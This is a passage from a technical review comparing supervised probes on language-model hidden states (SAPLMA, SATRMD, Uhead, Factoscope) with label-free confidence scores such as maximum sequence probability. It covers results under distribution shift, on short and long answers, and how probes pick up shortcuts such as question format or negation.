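Some estimators use only the question. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a separate text encoder turns each question into a fixed-length vector, and a statistical model uses that vector to estimate whether a language model will finish its reasoning and answer correctly. The encoder can be a general-purpose one such as BGE-M3. This method doesn't require access to the language model's internals, and the estimate is available before the model writes anything, so an operator can use it to choose a model or decide how many tokens to allow.

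Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, take the vector from the language model itself, after it reads the question but before it generates its first token. Their linear probe finds a single direction in these vectors, and questions the model will answer correctly tend to lie further along it. They trained the probe on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It also predicted success on other factual datasets, but did poorly on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

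An estimator of this kind must give every answer to a question the same score. If a model generates "Paris" in one sample and "London" in another, the two answers tie. Liu and colleagues' definition excludes such scores because it requires uncertainty to depend on the particular answer. When only one answer per question is scored, though, the estimator can still rank answers usefully, and the ranking will largely reflect how hard each question is for that model.

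Question difficulty may also explain why a probe appears to detect errors early. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on hidden states 48 tokens into the model's reasoning predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, on cases where no answer had yet appeared. The study then tested whether question difficulty could explain the result. The AUROC is imprecise because only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong.

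### SATMD and SATRMD: distance from good answers

Density-based methods describe what hidden states look like when the model answers well, then measure how far a new answer's hidden states depart from that pattern. SATMD stands for supervised average token-level Mahalanobis distance, and the extra R in SATRMD stands for "relative". Both methods come from *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*.

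The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, allowing for the cloud's shape. For token t at layer l, with hidden state h_l(t):

MD_l(t) = (h_l(t) − μ_l)ᵀ Σ_l⁻¹ (h_l(t) − μ_l)

Here μ_l is the mean of the cloud, and Σ_l is its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the hidden state had only two coordinates, unrelated to each other, with a mean of zero and variances of 4 and 1. A token at (2, 0) has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, and a token at (0, 2) has a distance of 2²/1 = 4. They are equally far from the centre in the ordinary sense, but the second lies in a direction where the cloud is narrow, so it is more unusual. (The formula gives a squared distance, which the literature often calls simply the distance.)

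The relative version subtracts the distance to a second cloud, with mean μ_l⁰ and covariance Σ_l⁰, built from the tokens the model generates for a general background dataset:

RMD_l(t) = MD_l(t) − MD_l⁰(t)

A rare symbol may be far from the centre of both clouds. The subtraction removes much of this general oddness and leaves what is unusual compared with good answers in particular. The background cloud can be built without labels.

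The full procedure for training the estimator is as follows.

1. Split the marked training answers into two parts.
2. In the first part, keep all the tokens of every good answer. On five of the datasets, including TriviaQA and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects), a good answer is one that matches the reference exactly. On the others, it is one with an AlignScore above 0.3. Labels enter here for the first time.
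3. At each layer, compute the mean and covariance of the hidden states of the kept tokens.
4. For each answer in the second part, good or bad, compute every token's distance at every layer and average over the tokens. A model with 32 layers yields 32 numbers per answer.
5. Reduce these numbers to ten with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most across answers. Distances at different layers rise and fall together, and a regression on all of them would tend to overfit.
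6. Fit a linear regression that predicts the negative of the answer's quality from the ten components. Labels enter a second time, as targets.
7. Recompute the means and covariances from the good answers in both parts, using the labels again to select tokens. The regression stays as it was.

Without the split, the regression would learn from distances that are too small, because tokens that helped to define a cloud lie closer to its centre than new tokens would. To score a new answer, the system computes its average distances, reduces them to ten components and applies the regression.

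The last step fits only eleven numbers, ten weights and a constant, compared with about a million for SAPLMA. But each layer's cloud also needs a covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries when a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. These entries are all estimated from tokens selected using the labels. The regression can also reverse the original idea by treating a large distance as a good sign at some layers, if good answers in the training data happen to lie far from the centre there.

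The selection in step 2 is crude, but it helps a great deal. It counts every token in a good answer as good, including filler words, and discards a bad answer even if most of it is accurate. On MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, keeping only good answers raised the PRR of the token-level distances by 0.2 to 0.3 over using all answers, before any regression. Earlier density methods, which averaged the hidden states over an answer and measured a single distance, mostly had a PRR near or below zero.

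At answering time, versions of SATRMD that also use MSP added only 5% to 8% to the running time, while methods that sample several answers added 315% to 700%.

### What labels add on familiar data

In an early measurement of the benefit, Liu and colleagues (2024) fitted random forests to hidden states and to features based on probability and entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. The table shows AUROC on MMLU. The label-free column gives the AUROC of the better of two scores, the probability of the chosen option and the entropy over all four.

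| Answering model | Best label-free score | Trained on probability and entropy features | Trained with its own hidden states | Trained with another model's hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.833 | 0.765 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.719 | 0.732 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.830 | 0.766 |

Supervision raised AUROC from 0.742 to 0.833 with Gemma-7B, but by only 0.021 with LLaMA2-7B. Labels alone helped little for both LLaMA models, where an estimator trained on probability and entropy features performed almost the same as the best label-free score. Most of the improvement came from the hidden states, which the labels made usable.

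Even on familiar data, Liu and colleagues' trained estimator fell behind the best label-free score on MMLU, TriviaQA and translation when the hidden states came from Gemma-7B and the answers from LLaMA3-8B. This contradicts their description of the approach as an upper bound on what label-free methods can achieve. For longer answers, their label-free scores used an average or an extreme value over the tokens instead of the product that defines MSP, so only the multiple-choice results can be compared directly with MSP.

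Stacey and colleagues (2026) compared most of the designs above. They trained each estimator to predict AlignScore, using 1,800 answers by Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B. The table gives in-distribution PRR, averaged over three datasets with short answers and three with long ones.

| Score | Short answers: Llama / Gemma | Long answers: Llama / Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.32 / 0.32 |
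| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.28 |
| SATRMD | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| SATMD | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.14 / 0.07 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.27 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.22 |
| MSP, no labels | 0.57 / 0.64 | −0.01 / −0.10 |

Stacey and colleagues modified two of these estimators. They applied Uhead to whole answers instead of claims, and used linear regression in Lookback Lens so that it could learn from graded marks. Lookback Lens was also at a disadvantage on TriviaQA, which provides no passage to look back at.

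For short answers, only Uhead beat MSP with both models, by 0.06 and 0.02. For long answers, every trained estimator beat MSP, but the best reached a PRR of only 0.32.

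## Where supervised estimators fall below the baseline

On short answers to familiar questions, the best supervised estimators beat MSP by a few hundredths of PRR. Even that small lead requires labelled answers to the kind of question users will ask. Operators often have none, because users turn to new subjects or because a company with labelled trivia answers adds a feature that summarises articles. The estimator must then score answers unlike those it was trained on.

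### The ProbeDrift experiment

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Hidden Failures in Robustness* (since retitled *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*). They trained more than 2,000 probes on answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their test procedure, ProbeDrift, uses six test datasets. Three have answers of about two words: SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA, and CoQA (questions from a conversation about a passage). The other three have answers that average between 21 and 54 words: PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research), XSum and CNN/DailyMail (both news articles to summarise).

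Every probe in the main comparison learns from 1,800 answers, with AlignScore as the target, and only the source of those answers changes. For a test on TriviaQA, the sources are:

| Degree of shift | Training answers |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 1,800 from TriviaQA |
| Leave-one-out | 200 from each of nine others: SciQ, CoQA, PubMedQA, MMLU, MedQUAD, TruthfulQA, XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SamSum |
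| One dataset, same task | 1,800 from MedQUAD |
| Several datasets, different task | 600 each from XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SamSum |
| One dataset, different task | 1,800 from SamSum (summaries of chat conversations) |

For the summarisation tests the roles reverse. SamSum becomes the same-task dataset, and the different-task answers come from question answering.

Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their steps mix several kinds of change, so the steps don't form a clean scale. For example, MedQUAD shares a task with TriviaQA, but its questions are medical and its answers are long, so moving a probe between the two datasets changes both the subject and the answer length. They average over test sets to reduce the effect of any single set's peculiarities.

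### Short answers

The next table gives PRR with Llama, averaged over the three short-answer datasets.

| Score | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
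| Uhead, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| SATMD | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| SATRMD | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| MSP, no labels | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

MSP has the same value in every column because nothing in it is fitted and the language model answers the same questions throughout. The columns differ in where the labels come from. MSP's score does vary by dataset. With Llama, it is 0.69 on TriviaQA, 0.58 on SciQ and only 0.45 on CoQA.

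Four of the seven probes score below MSP even on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. With Gemma, the middle-layer SAPLMA probe does too, scoring 0.58 against MSP's 0.64. Poor generalisation to other datasets therefore can't fully explain why these probes underperform.

When the training data come from outside the test distribution, no probe reaches a PRR of 0.57 in any of the 28 combinations of probe and shift. The closest is the middle-layer SAPLMA probe in the leave-one-out test, at 0.46. Averaged over the seven probes, PRR drops from 0.50 in-distribution to 0.22 with leave-one-out training and to between 0.03 and 0.10 for the other shifts. Eight of the 28 values are negative, and the lowest is −0.36, for the two-layer Uhead.

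The deficit varies widely by test set. In the leave-one-out condition, the middle-layer SAPLMA probe nearly ties with MSP on SciQ (0.57 against 0.58), but it trails by 0.13 on CoQA and by 0.21 on TriviaQA. When its labels come only from MedQUAD, its PRR on CoQA is 0.03, which is close to random rejection.

This probe shows the same pattern with Gemma. Its PRR on short answers falls from 0.58 in-distribution to 0.35 with leave-one-out training and 0.11 when trained on one dataset from the same task. Training on a different task gives 0.30 with several datasets and 0.21 with one. With Llama, only mixtures that contain MSP outperform MSP on unfamiliar short answers, by at most 0.04.

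The one ready-made probe in the comparison scored below MSP despite its bigger and more expensive training set. Obeso and colleagues had trained it on 10,000 examples in which individual entities, such as names, carried hallucination labels. Their method also adjusts the language model itself through a small set of added weights. Stacey and colleagues measured a PRR of 0.50 on SciQ, 0.26 on CoQA and 0.37 on TriviaQA, all below MSP, even though TriviaQA was one of the sources of the probe's training data. However, the test puts this probe at a disadvantage because it treats each whole answer as a single entity, a use Obeso and colleagues did not design it for.

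### Other marks and other seeds

This result could be an artefact of AlignScore, so Stacey and colleagues also scored the short Llama answers with ROUGE-L and exact match. MSP's PRR is 0.63 under ROUGE-L, compared with 0.49 for the best probe under shift, and 0.69 under exact match, compared with 0.48. MSP therefore beats all seven probes at every degree of shift. Under exact match, the in-distribution lead of the middle-layer SAPLMA probe also shrinks to 0.01. One mixture, HUQ-SATMD, beats MSP in the leave-one-out setting under AlignScore, but not under ROUGE-L or exact match.

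The fourth kind of mark, GPT-5's judgment of the answers, leaves more room for doubt because the middle-layer SAPLMA probe seems to hold up considerably better under it. On SciQ, the probe's leave-one-out PRR is 0.73 instead of 0.57, and its PRR after training on several datasets from another task is 0.63 instead of 0.35. Over the three short-answer datasets, its leave-one-out average is 0.54 and its different-task average is 0.48. Stacey and colleagues give no MSP figure under this judge, and MSP's PRR varies by as much as 0.12 between the other marks, so the probe's 0.54 can't be compared directly with the 0.57 that MSP scores under AlignScore.

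There is also no strong reason to dismiss the judge's marks. One of the researchers chose between pairs of outputs without seeing any scores, and the team measured how well each correctness function agreed with those choices using Somers' D, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no relation. AlignScore reached 0.84 on both SciQ and TriviaQA, while the judge reached 0.80 on SciQ and 0.94 on TriviaQA. With 50 pairs per dataset, these differences are too small to show which is better.

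Chance in training is another source of error. A random seed fixes arbitrary choices such as a network's starting weights, and the main results rest on a single seed. Stacey and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Llama over five seeds:

| Probe and test data | Shift | Main run | Mean of five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, last layer, SciQ | Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
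| SAPLMA, last layer, SciQ | Several datasets, different task | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| SAPLMA, middle layer, SciQ | Leave-one-out | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| SAPLMA, middle layer, SciQ | Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| SAPLMA, middle layer, three datasets | Leave-one-out | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| SAPLMA, middle layer, three datasets | Several datasets, different task | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

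A PRR of −0.33 suggests that a probe has learned something that makes it rank new outputs worse than chance, but the five-seed mean of −0.02 suggests only that it has learned nothing useful. Individual negative entries in the main table therefore deserve little weight, as do differences of 0.1 between two probes on a single dataset.

The gap to MSP is larger than this noise. On the three datasets in the last two rows (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA), MSP averages 0.42 with Llama, even though it scores about zero on PubMedQA. The middle-layer probe's five-seed means are 0.11 and 0.20 lower, or roughly four standard deviations in each case. The main run happened to overstate this probe's performance, so its true deficit on short answers is probably somewhat larger than in the main table.

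### Long answers

The finding that almost nothing beats MSP on unfamiliar data applies only to short answers. On the three datasets with long answers, MSP is at or below chance. The middle-layer SAPLMA probe beats it under every shift (see table), but the probe is also close to chance in most cases.

| Score on long answers | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
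|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer, Llama | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| MSP, Llama | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| SAPLMA, middle layer, Gemma | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| MSP, Gemma | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

An operator gains almost nothing from a PRR of 0.03, so beating MSP here is no reason to collect labels. Other scores that need no labels do about as well. Deg, which is based on agreement between sampled answers, averages 0.10 with Llama and 0.07 with Gemma on the same datasets. On CNN/DailyMail with Llama, perplexity reaches 0.24, matching the SAPLMA probe trained on that dataset. MSP reaches 0.10 there, which is higher than the probe's PRR under any of the four shifts. The ready-made probe from Obeso and colleagues, intended for long answers, averages −0.02.

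Marking long answers is also much harder than marking short ones. On XSum summaries, AlignScore's agreement with the human rater had a Somers' D of only 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.56. Changing how answers are marked can raise or lower a result considerably. When GPT-5 replaced AlignScore, the leave-one-out PRR of the middle-layer SAPLMA probe on PubMedQA rose from 0.04 to 0.32. But when the probe was trained on one dataset from another task, the same replacement lowered its PRR on CNN/DailyMail from −0.04 to −0.19. The probes' averages under AlignScore can fairly be called near chance, but how well the probes detect real errors in long texts is less certain.

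### Wins and losses on eleven datasets

ProbeDrift's three short-answer datasets happen to suit MSP. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks. It compares its own estimators, SATMD and SATRMD, with earlier ones, using the same two language models and the same measure, PRR, on eleven datasets, including GSM8k (school mathematics) and MMLU. Five of the datasets have results under both ROUGE-L and AlignScore, so each method has 16 results per language model. The paper also tests SAPLMA on the middle layer and Factoscope, a larger network that reads hidden states from all layers together with token probabilities.

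Supervised estimators often beat MSP when the training data is familiar. On Llama's answers, SAPLMA beats MSP in 11 of the 16 results, SATMD and SATRMD in 10 each, and Factoscope in 7. Some margins are wide, as on GSM8k, where SATRMD scores 0.61 and SAPLMA 0.60 against 0.38 for MSP, and on MedQUAD under AlignScore, where SATRMD scores 0.56 against 0.36 for MSP. On Gemma's answers, SATRMD beats MSP in 11 of the 16 results.

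The losses cluster by dataset. With Llama, all four supervised estimators fall below MSP on SciQ, CoQA, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, even though each was trained on the dataset in question. SciQ, CoQA and TriviaQA are ProbeDrift's short-answer datasets, but MSP doesn't always win when answers are short. MMLU answers are a single option, and Factoscope scores 0.73 on MMLU with Llama, while MSP scores 0.41. This result depends on the language model. With Gemma, MSP scores 0.78 on MMLU and beats both SATMD (0.66) and SATRMD (0.54).

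Many of the supervised estimators' wins on long answers come as much from MSP's weakness as from the labels. On PubMedQA with Gemma, measured by ROUGE-L, SATRMD leads MSP by more than a point of PRR, 0.54 against −0.53, but perplexity, which corrects for length, scores 0.56 without any labels. On MedQUAD with Gemma, also by ROUGE-L, perplexity scores 0.76 and SATRMD 0.61. Under AlignScore, SATRMD is ahead of perplexity on both datasets, by 0.10 and 0.16, so the labels do seem to help there, but comparing SATRMD only with MSP would greatly overstate their contribution.

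The developers then ran a leave-one-out test with Llama on five of the datasets. They trained each estimator on 400 answers from each of the remaining datasets and none from the test dataset. In the table, "familiar" means training on the test dataset's own training examples, "held out" means the leave-one-out condition, and ≈ 0 means a PRR within 0.1 of zero.

| Test dataset and mark | MSP | SAPLMA: familiar / held out | Factoscope: familiar / held out |
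|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum, ROUGE-L | 0.45 | 0.24 / 0.24 | ≈ 0 / ≈ 0 |
| SamSum, AlignScore | 0.22 | 0.31 / ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 / ≈ 0 |
| MedQUAD, ROUGE-L | 0.30 | 0.41 / ≈ 0 | 0.36 / ≈ 0 |
| MedQUAD, AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.49 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.10 |
| TruthfulQA, AlignScore | 0.28 | 0.11 / ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 / ≈ 0 |
| SciQ, AlignScore | 0.58 | 0.39 / ≈ 0 | 0.32 / 0.42 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 0.41 | 0.48 / ≈ 0 | 0.73 / ≈ 0 |

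With familiar data, SAPLMA beats MSP in four of these seven rows and Factoscope beats it in three, but with held-out data both trail MSP in all seven. The reversal is sharpest on MMLU, where Factoscope drops from 0.73 to 0.07 and SAPLMA from 0.48 to slightly below zero. Some of that drop may come from a change in target as well as data, because every estimator in the leave-one-out test learned to predict AlignScore, while the MMLU test measures whether the chosen option is correct. On SciQ, Factoscope instead improves from 0.32 to 0.42 when SciQ is absent from training, but it still falls short of MSP.

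In this test, the developers included SATMD and SATRMD only in versions that also use MSP, and one of those had a better average rank than MSP alone. ProbeDrift evaluates both methods without MSP on short answers, where the leave-one-out PRR with Llama is 0.35 for SATMD and 0.17 for SATRMD.

Both studies find that MSP wins on held-out short answers, but they disagree widely about how far SAPLMA falls. On SciQ with Llama, both give MSP a PRR of 0.58, and both take SAPLMA's inputs from the middle layer. Yet SAPLMA's leave-one-out PRR is 0.57 in ProbeDrift and near zero in the developers' test. The training mixtures differ somewhat, but there is also a gap on familiar data, with 0.63 against 0.39 on SciQ and 0.52 against 0.08 on CoQA. MSP's scores match on all three short-answer datasets, so the gap is unlikely to come from the questions or how the answers were marked. The two teams probably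 built or trained the probe differently. A single result for SAPLMA therefore measures one team's version of it, and a weak version can exaggerate how badly supervised estimators perform.

The developers also tested how well the methods pick out false claims in long answers generated by Mistral 7B Instruct. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. The simplest baseline, which multiplies the token probabilities within each claim, had 0.62. SATRMD did better, at 0.65, but claim-conditioned probability, which like the simplest baseline needs no labels, reached 0.72.

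### Predicting success from the question alone

A system that chooses between a cheap local model and an expensive remote one needs the same sort of score, because it sends a question to the remote model when the local one will probably fail. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) compared two ways of making that choice, using Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct as local models.

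The supervised estimators were logistic regressions whose main input was an embedding of the question, a vector that represents its text. They learned from 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with ten options. Each question had a label for whether the local model had answered it correctly. The unsupervised score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. This score ranks answers exactly as perplexity does, but it is certain to match MSP's ranking only when all the answers have the same number of tokens, so the results are only indirect evidence about MSP.

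On new MMLU-Pro questions, log-probability and the classifier that uses only the embedding perform about equally. Log-probability has an AUROC of 0.714 with Qwen, 0.650 with Llama and 0.678 with Mistral, compared with 0.664, 0.662 and 0.676 for the classifier. Only the difference with Qwen is statistically significant.

On TriviaQA, the same classifiers, still trained on MMLU-Pro, are barely better than guessing:

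| Average AUROC over three models | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.681 | 0.782 |
| Classifier trained on MMLU-Pro questions | 0.662 | 0.546 |

On TriviaQA, the classifier loses 0.116 and log-probability gains 0.101, so the two changes contribute about equally to the gap of 0.236. Log-probability ranks answers better on TriviaQA, perhaps because the answers are short and open-ended, so its gain is not a sign of robustness. Part of the gain may also come from marking errors on MMLU-Pro, since random errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. A judging model had to mark between 74% and 97% of the MMLU-Pro answers because the chosen option was hard to extract automatically, and in an audit of 100 answers two judges disagreed on 13%.

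The shift from MMLU-Pro to TriviaQA may not account for the classifier's whole loss. Nguyen did not train a classifier on TriviaQA, so there is no in-distribution figure to compare with 0.546. If the text of a trivia question reveals little about whether a model knows the answer, a classifier trained on TriviaQA might also have scored well below 0.66. Nguyen attributes the drop to the classifier learning which kinds of MMLU-Pro questions are easy.

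These classifiers are also weak supervised estimators. They don't use the model's answer or its hidden states as input, and Nguyen describes them as a simplified version of RouteLLM, a system for choosing between models. The experiment is good evidence against training a small classifier on question embeddings from one dataset and then using it on another. It provides little evidence about probes on hidden states.

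One of Nguyen's stated conclusions is too strong even for these classifiers. The abstract says that a supervised baseline trained on 1,000 labelled examples "never exceeds" the label-free signal. With Llama it does, by 0.662 to 0.650. The experiment with smaller training sets contains further exceptions:

| Local model | 25 training questions | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | About 1,000 | Log-probability, no training |
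|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.757 | 0.511 | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.620 | 0.714 |
| Llama | 0.624 | 0.470 | 0.692 | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.646 | 0.650 |
| Mistral | 0.484 | 0.624 | 0.671 | 0.566 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.678 |

The classifier beats log-probability with Qwen when trained on 25 questions, and with Llama when trained on 100 or 250. Most of this is probably luck, since the Qwen classifier falls from 0.757 to 0.511 when its training set doubles. The body of the paper makes the more defensible claim that the classifier never "consistently" exceeds log-probability. The figures for about 1,000 questions also differ from the main results, where the same classifier scores 0.016 to 0.044 higher. Given discrepancies of that size, the in-distribution comparison is best read as a tie.

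When the two scores tie, the one that needs no labels is still preferable, though neither is very good. Averaged over the three models, the local model answers 35.8% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly and the remote model 78.7%. Sending the 40% of questions with the lowest log-probability to the remote model raises accuracy to 55.8%, compared with an expected 53.0% for a random 40%. The classifier does have a practical advantage, because it takes less than a millisecond and works before the local model has written anything, while log-probability requires a full answer, which took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds on average.

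Nguyen's third kind of score is also available before the answer. The local model is given the question and asked whether it is confident of answering correctly, and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". On MMLU-Pro, where the prompt sometimes included related facts from a store of known answers, the score averages 0.605, below the classifier. On TriviaQA it averages 0.703, which is 0.157 higher than the classifier. Since this score doesn't use the answer either, a lack of access to the answer can't by itself explain why the trained classifier did so badly on TriviaQA.

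## Probes that learn features of the training data

Nguyen's classifier seems to have learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro questions are easy, which was almost no help on trivia. Any supervised estimator could fail the same way. Training leads a probe to use whatever features predict correctness in its training set. These could be signs that the model knows the answer, or just as easily the topic, format or difficulty of the question. An in-distribution test doesn't show which of these the probe uses, because they all still predict correctness there.

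### A probe that only detects the format

Suppose the training data consist of 100 reading questions, which come with a passage, and 100 trivia questions, which don't. The model gets 90% of the reading questions right and 40% of the trivia questions. A probe that detects only whether there is a passage gives every reading answer the same high score and every trivia answer the same low score.

The 130 correct and 70 wrong answers make 9,100 correct-wrong pairs. The probe puts 5,400 of these in the right order (a correct reading answer above a wrong trivia answer) and 400 in the wrong order. The other 3,300 are ties between answers of the same format. With ties counting as half, AUROC is (5,400 + 1,650) / 9,100, or 0.77. This probe can't tell a right answer from a wrong one within either format, even though 0.77 would be a respectable result for a real probe. On a test set with only trivia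 questions, its AUROC is 0.50. If the model gets 40% of the reading questions and 90% of the trivia questions right on new data, AUROC drops to 0.23.

A shortcut can also spoil a probe that has learned something useful. Suppose the probe ranks answers within each format with an AUROC of 0.75, but scores every reading answer above every trivia answer. Its overall AUROC is 0.87 on the training distribution and 0.32 after the swap, even though it still ranks answers equally well within each format.

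The accuracies in this example are invented, but gaps of this kind are common. In the ProbeDrift data, GPT-5 judged 86% of the answers to CoQA's questions about a passage to be correct, compared with 63% of the TriviaQA answers.

### How much the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well the question alone predicts whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. They gave each question to sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output. The classifier had no access to LLaMA's internals or its answer. They compared it with a probe on LLaMA's hidden state just before the answer, and with a confidence score based on the probabilities of the first answer token. They then split some datasets so that the test questions came from subject areas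 absent from training. For Mintaka, they also removed questions with only two possible answers, which a model can often get right by guessing.

| Dataset (AUROC) | Question only | Hidden-state probe | First-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Mintaka, new subjects, no two-way questions | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
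| Explain (long answers), original | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

On the original ParaRel data, a model given only the question predicts LLaMA's errors almost as well as a probe on LLaMA's hidden states. LLaMA's accuracy is close to 0 or 1 in many subject areas, so recognising the subject is nearly enough to predict an error. Seo and colleagues conclude that existing detectors rely heavily on such shortcuts. The comparison shows that features of the question could account for most of the probe's performance, but not that the probe uses them. The drop from 0.89 to 0.70 on new subjects is better evidence that it does.

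That drop has more than one cause. First-token probability also fell on ParaRel, from 0.71 to 0.60, although the shift in subjects should have little effect on a score with almost no parameters to fit. The subjects in the new test set probably vary less in difficulty, which makes ranking harder for every score.

The probe also beat first-token probability in every row, including those with new subjects. It lost this advantage on ParaRel and Mintaka only when Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word, which raised the AUROC of first-token probability on new subjects to 0.73 and 0.76. Shortcuts can therefore inflate a probe's in-distribution results without making it perform worse than a probability baseline.

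### New inputs and changed links

The two test sets in the reading and trivia example represent different kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, which changes how often each value of the probe's features h occurs, but the probability of a correct answer given h stays the same. A concept shift changes that probability.

The trivia-only test set is a covariate shift. The model still gets 40% of trivia questions right, as the probe learned, but that accuracy doesn't help rank one trivia answer against another. In a milder shift, with 20 reading and 180 trivia questions and the original accuracies, AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.59. A drop in performance on new data therefore doesn't prove that the link between question type and correctness has changed.

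Swapping the accuracies is a concept shift, so the relationship the probe learned no longer holds. More training data from before the swap would only reinforce that relationship.

Whether the link has changed also depends on which features h includes. A hidden state might encode both the format and whether the model has the relevant fact. The chance of a correct answer given both features could be the same in two datasets, even if the chance given the format alone differs greatly. A probe could then in principle learn a rule that works on both datasets, but training on only one does little to favor that rule over the shortcut of using the format alone.

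Negation is a clear case where the link between a learned feature and truth changes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, retested Azaria and Mitchell's method, SAPLMA, and found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reported an accuracy loss of roughly 20% on negated statements.

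In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A probe that detected whether two things belong together would behave this way. "Paris" and "France" go together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. Probes on the middle layers transferred well to negated statements, so the hidden states there support a rule that works for both kinds of sentence.

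### Readable in each dataset, but not in the same way

Stacey and colleagues examined how correctness information in Llama's hidden states changes from one dataset to another. They used partial least squares, a method that finds the directions in the hidden states that vary most closely with a target, here the rank of each answer's AlignScore. They kept only two directions, so the result is a very restricted linear probe that can be plotted in two dimensions.

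The table gives the rank correlation between this probe's predictions and the actual AlignScores on test data. A value of 1 means that both rank the test examples in the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

| Test dataset | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
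| PubMedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Directions fitted to PubMedQA work moderately well on new PubMedQA answers, while directions fitted to nine other datasets don't work there at all. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information remains under a shift, but that its relationship to the hidden states appears to change. The change is smaller on SciQ, where directions fitted to the other datasets do almost as well as SciQ's own.

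The correlations on the training data suggest that a shortcut contributes to the failure. Directions learned from the nine-dataset mixture used for the PubMedQA test reach a correlation of 0.62 on their own training answers, compared with only 0.38 for directions learned from PubMedQA. This is possibly because the datasets in the mixture have different average scores, so directions that tell the datasets apart predict part of the target. Such directions would be useless within a single new dataset, so this could explain a correlation near zero better than a negative one. Stacey and colleagues did not test this explanation.

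On PubMedQA, Llama answers some questions with a bare "yes" or "no" and elaborates on others, and the two types form separate groups in the plot. The bare answers have low AlignScores, so a probe trained on PubMedQA can improve its predictions by detecting them. The same rule could easily mislead it on SciQ, where answers average 1.5 words. Even within PubMedQA, separating the two groups isn't enough for good performance, because most answers are elaborated.

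Some of the failure on PubMedQA may be due to how the answers were graded rather than to the probe, since the SAPLMA probe did much better there when GPT-5 judged the answers.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

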